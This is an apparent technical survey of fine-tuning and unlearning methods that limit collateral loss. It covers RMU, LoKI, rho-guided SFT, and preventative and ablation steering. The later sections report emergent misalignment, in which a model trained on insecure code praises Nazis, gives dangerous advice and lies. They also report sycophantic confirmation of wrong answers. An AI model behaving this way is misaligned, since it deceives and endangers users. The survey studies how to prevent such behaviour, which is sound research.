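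Raising k with λ fixed both enlarges the protected set and increases the total penalty. A full-size penalty with a smaller λ might have worked as well as k = 768, so the sweep doesn't show that the directions with the largest gains are the right ones to protect.

The benefit outside mathematics is also smaller than the table suggests, because those scores use one answer per question. With four answers per question, the advantage of k = 768 over ordinary fine-tuning fell from 3.6 points to 0.1 for Llama and from 2.0 to 0.8 for Qwen. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 1.6 points.

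Most of the larger Qwen model's loss was in instruction-following, where its score fell from 64.2% to 54.5% without protection and to 58.3% with k = 768. Its scores on three tests of science and specialist knowledge rose during training. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 66.4% to 62.4% without protection and to 61.4% with it. None of these benchmarks directly tests recall of individual facts, so the evidence that the penalty protects such recall is weak.

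### Drift in weights and activations

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures in two ways how far training moves a model internally. The first measure is the average angle between the output directions with the largest gains before training and those with the largest gains after it. The second is the distance that training moves the average activation over all the prompts in a benchmark. Such a shift differs from narrowing of representations, because activations can move without losing any dimensions.

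The penalty reduced rotation in most layers of all three models, and the average activations usually stayed closer to the original than after ordinary fine-tuning. But less drift did not reliably mean smaller losses outside mathematics. The paper also tests Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method often moved the average activations furthest, yet the model lost 3.5 points outside mathematics, compared with 4.6 with the rotation penalty. It also learned less mathematics with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, so developers who rely on drift alone could misjudge both the damage and the gain.

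### Stronger protection in lower layers

Another approach is to vary the strength of protection from layer to layer. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, add this penalty to LoRA:

η × Σ aₗ × ‖ΔWₗ‖²

Here ΔWₗ is LoRA's addition to the weights in layer l, η sets the overall strength and aₗ sets the relative strength for that layer. Zhang and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that general knowledge sits mainly in the lower layers, so they set aₗ to 1 in the lowest third of the network, reduce it through the middle third and keep it at a small constant in the top third.

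In one Fora experiment, researchers trained Llama 7B on 170,000 commonsense questions. Its MMLU score fell from 29.8% to 28.3% with the penalty and to 23.1% with ordinary LoRA. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test that the training covered, was also higher with the penalty (65.6%) than with ordinary LoRA (61.3%).

The MMLU result is weak evidence of preserved knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the original model scored less than five points above that. The 23.1% also comes from another group's paper. A later comparison by Zhang and colleagues gives 25.7% for LoRA after commonsense training, which would halve the advantage. After two further rounds of training, on mathematics and instructions, the scores were 23.6% with the penalty and 23.3% without it.

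They did not test a uniform penalty, so the benefit might come from restraining LoRA in general. A separate experiment gives better support for treating layers differently. Training only the two lowest layers on mathematics lowered MMLU from 43.95% to 40.37% and left the score on AddSub, a set of arithmetic problems, at 3.29%. Training only the two highest layers left MMLU at 43.85% and raised AddSub to 13.42%. Changing the lowest layers therefore lowered MMLU more without improving arithmetic, at least in that model and on that task.

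### LoKI and the choice of weights

In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues protect a model by choosing in advance which weights may change. They work with the down matrices of the MLP layers, where each row produces one number in the layer's output. They run MMLU questions through the model and estimate each row's contribution to the answers by scaling the contribution from zero to its actual value in seven steps and averaging the gradient over those steps. They then train the same percentage of rows, q, in every layer, choosing those that contribute least, and freeze the rest of the model. A smaller q gives stronger protection.

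Wang and colleagues are among the few in this group to test factual recall directly, using the trivia questions in TriviaQA. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to use software tools, and its TriviaQA score fell from 65.8% to 65.5% with LoKI (q at 30) and to 64.6% with ordinary LoRA, so the model lost few facts with either method. The average decline over six benchmarks was 1.2% with LoKI and 16.1% with LoRA, but most of LoRA's decline came from two commonsense tests.

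A smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, lost more. When it was trained with LoKI at q = 30 to rate how relevant texts are to a search query, its TriviaQA score fell from 24.4% to 20.1%, a loss of more than a sixth. The average decline over the six benchmarks was only 0.46%, because a large gain on a commonsense test offset this loss. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights reduced TriviaQA to 4.7%, so LoKI still prevented most of the damage.

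Changing the strength of protection made little difference to factual recall. The small model's TriviaQA score stayed between 19.8% and 20.5% as q rose from 5 to 30, while performance on the new task improved. Wang and colleagues used lower learning rates for larger q, which may have offset the weaker protection.

The choice of rows mattered much more. With q fixed at 10, the average decline was 8.9% when Wang and colleagues gave every layer the same quota of low-contribution rows. It was 30.5% when they chose the lowest-contributing rows from the whole model without quotas, and 39.0% when they chose the highest-contributing rows the same way. Spreading the changes evenly over the layers seems to have helped more than picking rows with low scores. They did not test random rows with equal quotas, which would show whether the scores are needed at all.

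## Interventions that narrow internal representations: RMU unlearning and rho-guided fine-tuning

In the methods described so far, changes in a model's activations are side effects to be limited. RMU and rho-guided fine-tuning instead reshape activations in ways that may narrow them. RMU makes a model forget a subject by pushing its activations on unwanted text towards a single target. Rho-guided fine-tuning trains a model to keep true statements more probable than false ones, and its developer found that the model then used fewer internal directions for the behaviours he studied. Each method has its own protection strength, so both can be used to test whether stronger protection causes narrowing.

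### How to compute effective dimension

Researchers run many texts through a model, record the activations at one layer and find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Each direction accounts for a share, p, of the total variance.

The 90% variance count is the smallest number of directions whose shares add up to at least 90%. RankMe is a smoother measure, because it takes every share into account:

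RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

If five directions have equal shares, both measures give 5. The table also includes the formula from the beginning, Tr(A)² / Tr(A²), which equals 1 / Σ pᵢ².

| Shares of variance (%) | 90% count | RankMe | 1 / Σ pᵢ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50, 30, 12, 5, 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 50, 41, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 88, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

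The activations in the last row are much more concentrated than those in the row above, but the 90% count is the same. The count also ignores the last tenth of the variance, and weak directions can matter a lot. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia 1B's activations, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, which is no better than guessing (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, NeurIPS 2025). Removing the strongest directions instead made little difference.

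### Compressing weights is something else

Truncated SVD compresses a model's weights, not its activations. It removes from a weight matrix the pairs of input and output directions with the smallest singular values. The matrix's output can then vary in fewer directions, but the activations may still vary in as many as before, because each layer adds its output to the activations from earlier layers. Conversely, fine-tuning can make activations line up along one direction while every weight matrix keeps its full rank.

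Compressing a model's weights is easy to confuse with rho-guided fine-tuning because the same toolkit does both. *rho-eval v2.2*, the toolkit's page on the Python software repository PyPI, describes a compression procedure that keeps 70% of the directions in most attention matrices, freezes the lowest 75% of layers and briefly fine-tunes the rest. On 20 general-knowledge items, the factual score fell from 0.746 to 0.725 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.743 to 0.705 in Mistral 7B. According to the documentation, MLP layers should not be compressed at all because this destroys the model.

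It also presents truncated SVD as a way to remove noise, since compression sometimes improved scores, but the evidence is weak. Qwen's score on popular false memories, such as misspelled brand names, rose from 0.829 to 0.943, but that test has only six items, so two swaps between neighbours in the ranking can produce the whole improvement. On a medical test with five items, Qwen's score went from −0.7 to 0.6 when SVD kept 50% of the directions, and to −0.9 when it kept 90%.

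Bryan Sanchez, who develops the toolkit, also varied the number of frozen layers during the fine-tuning that follows compression. Qwen's overall factual score improved by 0.031 with no layers frozen, by 0.072 with 75% frozen and by 0.050 with 90% frozen. Its score for resisting social stereotypes improved most, by 0.093, with 25% frozen. If these differences are real, no single number of frozen layers is best for both scores. But the model had been compressed, so the results don't show what freezing would do in ordinary fine-tuning.

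### RMU's forget and retain terms

Unlearning is training that aims to remove specified knowledge and leave the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge together with a method for removing such knowledge, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU minimizes

average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over unwanted text + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over retained text

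Here h(x) is the model's activation at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model for the same text. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, and c sets the target's distance along it. The retained text is the protected set, and α is the protection strength. According to *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), RMU updates weights only in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

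*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that RMU draws the entries of its random direction u from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so they are all positive. Two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so different runs push activations in broadly similar directions.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that RMU's push lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or meaningless answers. The paper also reports that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Activations tend to be larger there, so a fixed c may be too small to dominate them. The paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, scales c to the size of the original activation and works in most layers.

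Whether RMU narrows representations depends partly on whether the average activation is subtracted before RankMe is calculated. Suppose that activations on unwanted text average zero and have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions. Training then moves every activation halfway to a target 20 units away in a third direction. With the average subtracted, the variances fall to 1 and 0.25, but their shares are still 80% and 20%, so RankMe stays at 1.65. Without the subtraction, 99% of the total squared activation lies along the target direction, and RankMe drops to 1.08. Either way, the differences between unwanted texts are now small compared with what their activations share. This follows from RMU's loss and is not a measurement of a real model.

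### What low and high α do

If RMU changed a single linear layer with fixed inputs, its loss would have the same form as MEMIT's, with α in place of λ. The formula for a single edit then shows the effect of α. Let general text vary mostly along the first of two axes, with C = diag(1, 0.01) as before. Let the unwanted text have the key (0.6, 0.8), and let harmless text on a neighbouring subject have the key (0.8, 0.6). The retained text contains only general text, for which (1, 0) is a typical key. Each figure is a shift as a share of the full push:

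| α | Unwanted text | General text | Neighbouring text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 96% |
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 74% |
| 64 | 50% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.1% | 5% |

With no retain term, the representations of general text move along with those of the unwanted text. A very high retain weight α prevents unlearning. Intermediate values protect general text well but don't specifically protect the neighbouring subject, whose representations always move about three quarters as far as those of the unwanted text. Protecting that subject would require adding text about it to the retained set.

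The original RMU used general text such as WikiText as its retained set. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* replaces this with text from the same tasks as the unwanted documents and reports that RMU still worked.

### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* that earlier studies of RMU and similar unlearning methods found minimal effects on the standard tests MMLU, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench (a test of written answers). They then looked for "knowledge holes", harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, excluding any question whose answer appears in the unwanted text.

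RMU and three other methods were tested in two ways. In the first test, a language model wrote harmless questions about keywords taken from the unwanted text. The keyword "mix", for example, could lead to a question about cooking. The second test used reinforcement learning to train another model to find questions, on any subject, that the unlearned model would answer badly. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

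Ko and colleagues highlight cases where 75.2% of answers to the keyword questions and 98.7% of answers to the searched questions got the lowest grade. The 98.7% rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet such a failure, because the researchers kept only searched questions that had already produced gibberish, which made a rate close to 100% almost inevitable. The 75.2% rate is more informative because the keyword questions did not depend on the unlearned model's answers. However, it may not apply to RMU, since the four methods may differ considerably.

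Ko and colleagues tried retraining the model on the questions it had failed after unlearning, and also adding these questions to the retained set and repeating the unlearning. Both were only partial remedies, since they brought back some of the unwanted knowledge or caused new failures elsewhere. A larger protected set can therefore shift damage to other knowledge as well as reduce it.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also process images. It finds the holes in harmless inputs whose internal representations are close to those of the unwanted material. A hole can come from the text, the image or their combination.

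### How far the damage spreads

Ordinary encyclopedia text gives a better idea of how common the damage is. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and built 100 sets of 50 passages to unlearn. They did not test RMU. Their harshest method was gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted passages worse and has no retain term, so its protection strength is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of gradient ascent were:

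| Passages | Perplexity after / before | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same subject area | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other subject areas | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Accuracy refers to closed-book multiple-choice questions written from the passages. It fell almost as much in other subject areas as in the same area, and the drop in those other areas was about a third of the drop on the unlearned passages. Perplexity suggests more damage, since it more than doubled even on unrelated text. Much of that rise must reflect damage to the model's general ability to predict text, because comparatively few answers changed.

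Two gentler methods raised perplexity on the unlearned passages by only 5% to 65%, depending on the method and model. They did less damage elsewhere, partly because they removed less. Su and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the perplexity ratio on other text by the logarithm of the ratio on the unlearned text. A result of 0 means no collateral loss, and 1 means the other text was damaged as much as the target. The averages in the table give 0.78 for text on the same subject and 0.52 for text on other subjects.

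They also tried to predict this ratio before any unlearning, mainly from the texts themselves. For gradient ascent on Llama, their three predictors explained 57% to 71% of the variation in an unseen subject area. The closeness of the passages to unlearn to the passages at risk was the most useful information. This fits the results for knowledge editing and for invented place names, where damage also grew with overlap.

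A more precise protected set may let a method remove more of the targeted knowledge while preserving more of the rest. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) restricts unlearning to directions that the retained text does not use, much as AlphaEdit is designed to do for edits. In both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr 7B, the method lowered scores on hazardous knowledge more than RMU did, and MMLU scores on subjects close to the unlearned ones were slightly higher than with RMU.

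### Rho-guided fine-tuning

Sanchez's rho-guided SFT (2026) addresses a different kind of collateral loss, in which fine-tuning makes a model worse at telling true from false or toxic from harmless. His toolkit tests this without having the model generate text. For a factual item, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in true and false versions of a statement.

The toolkit labels all its scores ρ, the usual symbol for a rank correlation, but some are shares of correct answers. PyPI's *rho-eval*, an earlier release with fewer tests, shows that Qwen2.5 7B's bias score of 0.773 is 232 correct answers out of 300. The sycophancy scores appear to work the same way, since 0.120 equals 18 out of 150.

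Rho-guided SFT adds a contrastive term to the ordinary training loss. Its weight λ_ρ is the protection strength, and it includes a margin γ. A loss of this type usually has the form

SFT loss + λ_ρ × average of max(0, γ − (confidence in true − confidence in false))

With γ = 0.1, a pair incurs a penalty of 0.05 if the model's confidence is 0.40 in the true statement and 0.35 in the other. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1.

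The results on PyPI for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct come from five training runs with different random seeds. One pass of plain SFT reduced the score for distinguishing toxic from harmless statements from 0.145 to −0.003. A score so close to zero shows only that the model no longer made the distinction, although Sanchez calls the change an inversion. Adding the contrastive term repaired the damage, more so at higher λ_ρ. The method's advantage over plain SFT was 10.8 standard deviations for toxicity and 13.7 for bias, and the effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

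These numbers look large because the standard deviation measures only the variation between runs, which was tiny, so they are evidence that the effect is repeatable, not that it is large. The size of the toxicity effect is also hard to judge because the toolkit's general audit scores the same original model's toxicity at 0.521 instead of 0.145.

The reported benefit of the contrastive term for factual knowledge is that scores vary less between runs. The standard deviation of the factual score was 0.105 with plain SFT and 0.039 with the contrastive term. A developer who runs plain SFT only once could therefore get a model that retains more or less factual knowledge than is typical for the method.

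Training on the contrastive term alone caused its own collateral loss, lowering the score for refusing harmful requests by 0.084. When Sanchez combined the term with ordinary SFT, the score rose by 0.014. The term protects only the distinctions in its pairs, so something else must preserve refusal, and here the SFT examples seem to have done so.

Without the margin (γ = 0), the bias score fell by 0.011, compared with a rise of 0.034 at γ = 0.1. On 300 questions, that is about three fewer correct answers instead of ten more. Sanchez concludes that the margin is needed to keep the contrastive loss from pushing too far. In the usual form of the loss, however, removing the margin weakens the term, because the penalty stops once the true statement scores as high as the false one. Too little protection is therefore a more natural explanation for the drop than too much.

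### Narrower subspaces without rotation

A behavioural subspace is the set of directions along which activations differ between, for example, true and false statements. According to the PyPI summary of *rho-eval v2.6.0*, rho-guided SFT reduced the effective dimension of these subspaces without rotating them, but the summary doesn't give the size of the reduction. Rotation is a separate kind of change, which *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* tries to limit in the weights.

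A subspace can become narrower even if the model loses nothing. Suppose the activations for two true statements differ from those for their false counterparts by (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The first direction accounts for 80% of the total squared difference, so two directions are needed to reach 90%. If training doubles only the first component, which both differences share, they become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The first direction now accounts for 94%, so one direction is enough. The second direction is as strong as before, but the signal that distinguishes true from false has grown, which is what a contrastive loss rewards.

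Sanchez's measurements of an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B show how much these subspaces differ before any such training. At the 90% threshold, bias detection took up two to six dimensions depending on the layer, and a single direction held 56% to 89% of the variance. Sycophancy took up as many as nine. The factual and toxicity subspaces levelled off at ten, which may be the most the analysis could record. If so, the analysis would miss any narrowing above ten dimensions.

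The subspaces for bias and sycophancy were closer together than any other pair, at angles of 81° to 84°, where 90° would mean no overlap. Random ten-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations would be about 85° to 88° apart, so the overlap is only slightly greater than chance. Sanchez treats it as evidence that the two behaviours are entangled.

### Steering against sycophancy

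Stronger evidence of entanglement comes from activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs. Sanchez built the vectors from contrasts between the toolkit's test items and tried six layers and eight strengths on Qwen2.5 7B. At layer 17, the strongest setting raised sycophancy resistance from 0.120 to 0.413. The model resisted the user's view in 62 of 150 cases instead of 18, which is still less than half. Bias detection fell from 0.773 to 0.543, a loss of 69 correct answers out of 300 questions.

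Reducing the strength of the sycophancy vector made both the gain in sycophancy resistance and the loss in bias detection smaller. Sanchez then added a second vector at layer 14, intended to protect bias detection. When the sycophancy vector was weak, the second vector raised the bias score slightly, from 0.740 to 0.760 in one series. With the sycophancy vector at full strength, the bias score ended at about 0.40, lower than with the sycophancy vector alone. Across these combinations, bias detection fell by about 0.14 for each gain of 0.1 in sycophancy resistance. The factual score hardly changed; it was 0.474 before steering and 0.454 at its lowest.

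Steering adds the same vector to every activation at a layer, so the activations there vary as much as before. It still caused a loss of bias detection, so collateral loss can occur without narrowing at that layer. The trade-off also varies between models. A similar combination of vectors made Mistral 7B more sycophantic, and its bias score fell from 0.797 to 0.493.

All of these results come from one author, who used models of about 7 billion parameters and small sets of test items. Version 2.2 had only 56 factual items and version 2.6.0 has 206, mostly about English-language and Western subjects. Using the same items to build the steering vectors and to test them may also exaggerate the gains.

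### Does stronger protection cause narrowing?

RMU's retain term counteracts narrowing by penalizing any departure from the original activations on retained text. If its weight, α, is high enough to keep those activations in place, it also preserves their effective dimension. Any penalty that pulls a model back towards its old state does the same if it is strong enough.

The contrastive term in rho-guided SFT trains the model towards a separate target rather than pulling it back, and a higher λ_ρ moves it further towards that target. Narrowing may well increase with λ_ρ, but that would be because of what the term trains the model to do, not because a developer uses it for protection. Sanchez could test this by measuring the effective dimension at several values of λ_ρ on statements he did not use in training.

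Contrastive training doesn't always narrow a model as a whole. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured RankMe across the three training stages that turned Llama 3.1 8B into the assistant Tülu 3.1. It rose during SFT and again during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, much as rho-guided SFT does with true and false statements. It fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. These measurements describe the final layer's activations on ordinary web text, while Sanchez measured particular behaviours, so a model could use more directions overall but fewer to tell true from false.

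Narrowing also does not reliably mean that a model has lost knowledge. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that representations widened for a long phase of pretraining and then narrowed, and that most of the improvement in factual recall on TriviaQA came during the narrowing. They also found that SFT could widen representations and still make a model less robust. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small OLMo model taken from different points in its pretraining. The copies with longer pretraining and a higher RankMe did better on the kind of data used for fine-tuning but worse on a different instruction dataset.

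The narrowing under RLVR coincided with less varied solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model solved more than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem but fewer with 256, because it had become worse at finding rare solutions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, so whatever reduced the variety may also have caused the narrowing.

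In another of Sanchez's experiments, protection involved no narrowing. He froze an entire model and trained a small adapter, with 29 million parameters, that changes only the model's output scores. The model's internal activations for a given text, and therefore their effective dimension, could not change. According to PyPI, the model learned to follow instructions with no loss on MMLU. Adapters that altered internal activations reduced factual accuracy by 5.0% to 8.5%.

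## Blocking an unwanted trait during training: preventative steering and selective generalization

A developer who fine-tunes a model may want to preserve its good behavior as well as its knowledge. But protecting its behavior can itself make the model lose old facts or fail to learn new ones.

The best-known threat to a model's conduct is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original case. After training to write insecure code without warning the user, a model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied in response to factual questions. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 47.4%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the model lost facts, because a model can give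 a false answer while still storing the true one.

Emergent misalignment is hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length produced most of the apparent effect of a few good examples, which had seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual score changes with the judge and the threshold, and that it doesn't separate misconduct from a general loss of capability. Small differences between methods therefore deserve little weight.

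### How preventative steering works

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025. It uses a persona vector, a direction in the activations that represents a trait such as "evil", sycophancy or hallucination. The method has four steps:

1. Have the model answer the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful.
2. Average the activations over each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector e.
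3. During fine-tuning, replace the activation h with h + α × e, where α is the protection strength.
4. Remove the vector when training ends.

Adding a trait during training can protect a model from acquiring it, because the weights then need to contribute less of the trait to fit the data. Suppose that fitting the data requires an activation of 3 along e, and that the original model's activation is 0. If the added vector contributes α, training adjusts the weights until their own contribution w reaches 3 − α.

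| α | Activation along e once the vector is gone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 |

At α = 3, the vector produces as much of the trait as the training data contain, so training does not push the weights in that direction. Above 3, training pushes the weights against the vector, and the finished model shows less of the trait than the original did.

With steering at inference, by contrast, the developer fine-tunes the model without protection and then subtracts the vector whenever the model runs, so the subtraction can also affect answers to factual questions.

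### Teaching facts without teaching invention

The method's developers compared the two kinds of steering while training Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 question-answer pairs. They suspected that learning unfamiliar facts could make a model more likely to state things it has no basis for. To measure this, they had another language model score its answers to 20 test questions for hallucination, from 0 to 100.

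Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering returned the hallucination score to its baseline of about 20. Steering at inference did so at a strength of 2.0, but it reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score. Preventative steering did so at a strength of 1.25, and it left accuracy at 79% and largely preserved the MMLU score.

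The developers consider these side effects minor, but with preventative steering the model learned about one-seventh fewer new facts than it would have without it, so the method also blocked some of the intended learning. The evidence about old facts is weaker because it comes from a multiple-choice exam, which could miss the kind of loss that Kaplan and colleagues found.

The result also bears on the dispute about why training on new facts causes hallucinations. If steering along a single direction prevents these hallucinations, a general tendency to make up answers is probably part of the cause. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kaplan and colleagues' interference account, because they counted only errors on facts the model already knew.

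Preventative steering also affected traits that the training data would not have induced. The developers fine-tuned the same model on correct medical advice and on answers it had written. Its evil score was already near zero and stayed there. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero, as expected from the one-number example when α is larger than the data require. Its MMLU score hardly changed.

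In a preliminary test of fine-tuning on correct medical advice, steering with the evil vector even prevented a loss of MMLU accuracy. The original model scored 72.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 68.8%, but fine-tuning with the vector at a strength of 3.0 left it at 72.3%. Both methods reduced the rate of medical mistakes from 12% to 4%, so the vector did not preserve MMLU accuracy by preventing the model from learning.

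### A stable MMLU score can hide other changes

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for side effects that MMLU would not reveal. They fine-tuned three models on data that strongly induce hallucination or sycophancy and raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any series. Refusal of harmful requests changed much more. With the hallucination data, the results in percent were:

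| Model | Hallucination at strength 3 | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The vector meant to prevent hallucination did far more to restore refusal. This may be partly because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had damaged refusal, and steering undid some of that damage. With the sycophancy data, the changes were small and inconsistent. In Llama, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while results on another safety test improved slightly.

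Hallucination stayed high in Tang and colleagues' experiments, although the method's developers had brought it back to its baseline. Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on true facts, while the developers steered all layers and trained on data chosen to induce hallucination. Because the number of steered layers differed, steering strengths in the two studies are not comparable. Each of Tang and colleagues' results comes from a single run.

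### What strong steering blocks

The training data may contain harmless lessons along with the unwanted trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested whether steering lets these through. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on cruel and manipulative advice, steering one layer with the evil vector, and scored the trained model's answers from 0 to 100:

| α | Evil score after training |
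|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 1.5 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the direction matters.

Grant and colleagues then rewrote all the training answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective method should let the model learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals, compared with 50.8% at α = 2. At α = 3 and above, steering blocked nearly all of the evil trait, but it also blocked the capitals. The missing facts in the developers' experiment may be a milder case of the same effect, though neither study tested this.

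The capitals and the measurements of training error are both a problem for the simple account in which the vector only removes the reason to learn the trait. Before training, adding the vector reduced the model's error on the evil data most at α = 0.75. Close to that point, the gradient along the vector changed from strengthening the trait to weakening it, as the one-number example predicts. The example also predicts that a model trained at α = 1 would show no trait, but it scored 63.3. At α = 2, where the protection was better, the vector raised the error above its level without steering.

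The model can evidently learn the trait through other directions as well. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient along the persona vector and did not steer, the evil score after one pass through the data was 89.6, compared with 90.0 with normal training. When they forced the gradient along that vector to point away from the trait, the score was 0.5. They conclude that reversing the gradient is one of the ways preventative steering works but does not fully explain it.

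### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does roughly the opposite: it removes the unwanted direction during training. As *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* explains, the researchers first fine-tune a model without protection and find the main directions in which its activations differ from the original model's. They read texts that activate each direction strongly and pick out those that seem to represent misconduct, such as violence or illegal activity. They then fine-tune again with

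h̃ = h − VVᵀh

where the columns of V are the chosen directions. The activations can't vary along these directions during training, and gradients can't pass through them. This narrows the representations, but only temporarily, because the finished model runs without the projection.

CAFT reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, and both models could still write insecure code. When models wrote the same amount of insecure code, those trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than those trained with CAFT. Directions that the researchers picked by reading worked better than random ones.

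Adding a direction and removing it can both work, partly because zero is not a neutral value. If a model's activation along a direction is normally −2, setting it to 0 has the same effect as adding 2, which is a form of preventative steering. To check this explanation, the researchers tested the two parts of CAFT separately: changing the activations and blocking the gradients. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, it had no effect, and blocking only the gradients gave most of the benefit. The researchers don't know why the models differ.

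### Protecting conduct with a few hundred examples

Steering and CAFT require a developer to know which trait to block. The alternative is to supply examples of good conduct and hope that protecting them protects good conduct in general. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of using such examples:

- Mixed training adds the good examples to the new training data. Up-weighting them makes them count for more.
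- A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs on the good examples close to the original model's.
- A representation constraint does the same for the activations in each layer.
- Gradient projection removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient of the good examples.
- Safe LoRA restricts the weight changes to directions in which an aligned model differs from the raw model it came from.
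- DPO trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones while it learns the task.
- O-LoRA learns the task and the good conduct in separate low-rank additions at right angles to each other.

In the two-weight example from the beginning, the task's gradient is (1, 1). If the gradient of the good examples lies along w, gradient projection leaves (0, 1), so only u changes. This method has no adjustable strength. For most of the other methods, Azarbal and colleagues varied the strength and plotted each method's curve of task performance against alignment.

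In the first experiment, Qwen3 8B learned to give harmful medical advice. The aim was to confine the bad advice to medical questions, as a controlled stand-in for any behaviour that is acceptable in only one context. About 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers formed the protected set. Mixing them into the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Up-weighting them restored alignment, but the model learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of alignment and task learning, though all the methods involved a trade-off between the two.

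In the second experiment, on sycophancy, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user either asked for the answer or proposed one, which was always correct. The model improved at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including false claims about capital cities and medicine. Azarbal and colleagues counted only cases where the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so missing knowledge does not explain these errors.

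The protected set consisted of replies that corrected false claims about capitals. Gradient projection gave the best result, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. But results varied widely across the six training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

### Why a small sample may not protect what it represents

A model can reproduce 300 good answers and still behave badly everywhere else. Ordinary training on an example only raises the probability of one next token at each position. A KL penalty on the same example also discourages changes in the probabilities of the other possible tokens.

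Where the answers came from may also matter. One of the researchers, replying to a reader, explained that the model had not written the good answers. Mixed training therefore taught it patterns from another dataset, whereas the KL penalty kept it close to its own behavior. Marek and colleagues and Shi and colleagues ran into the same problem when they replayed text from other sources. Some of the good answers were also not very good, because their dataset only marks which of two answers is better.

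Azarbal and colleagues also built a small artificial case. They taught a Gemma model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals, and positive and negative emotions. They then changed the rule for positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category dropped to zero.

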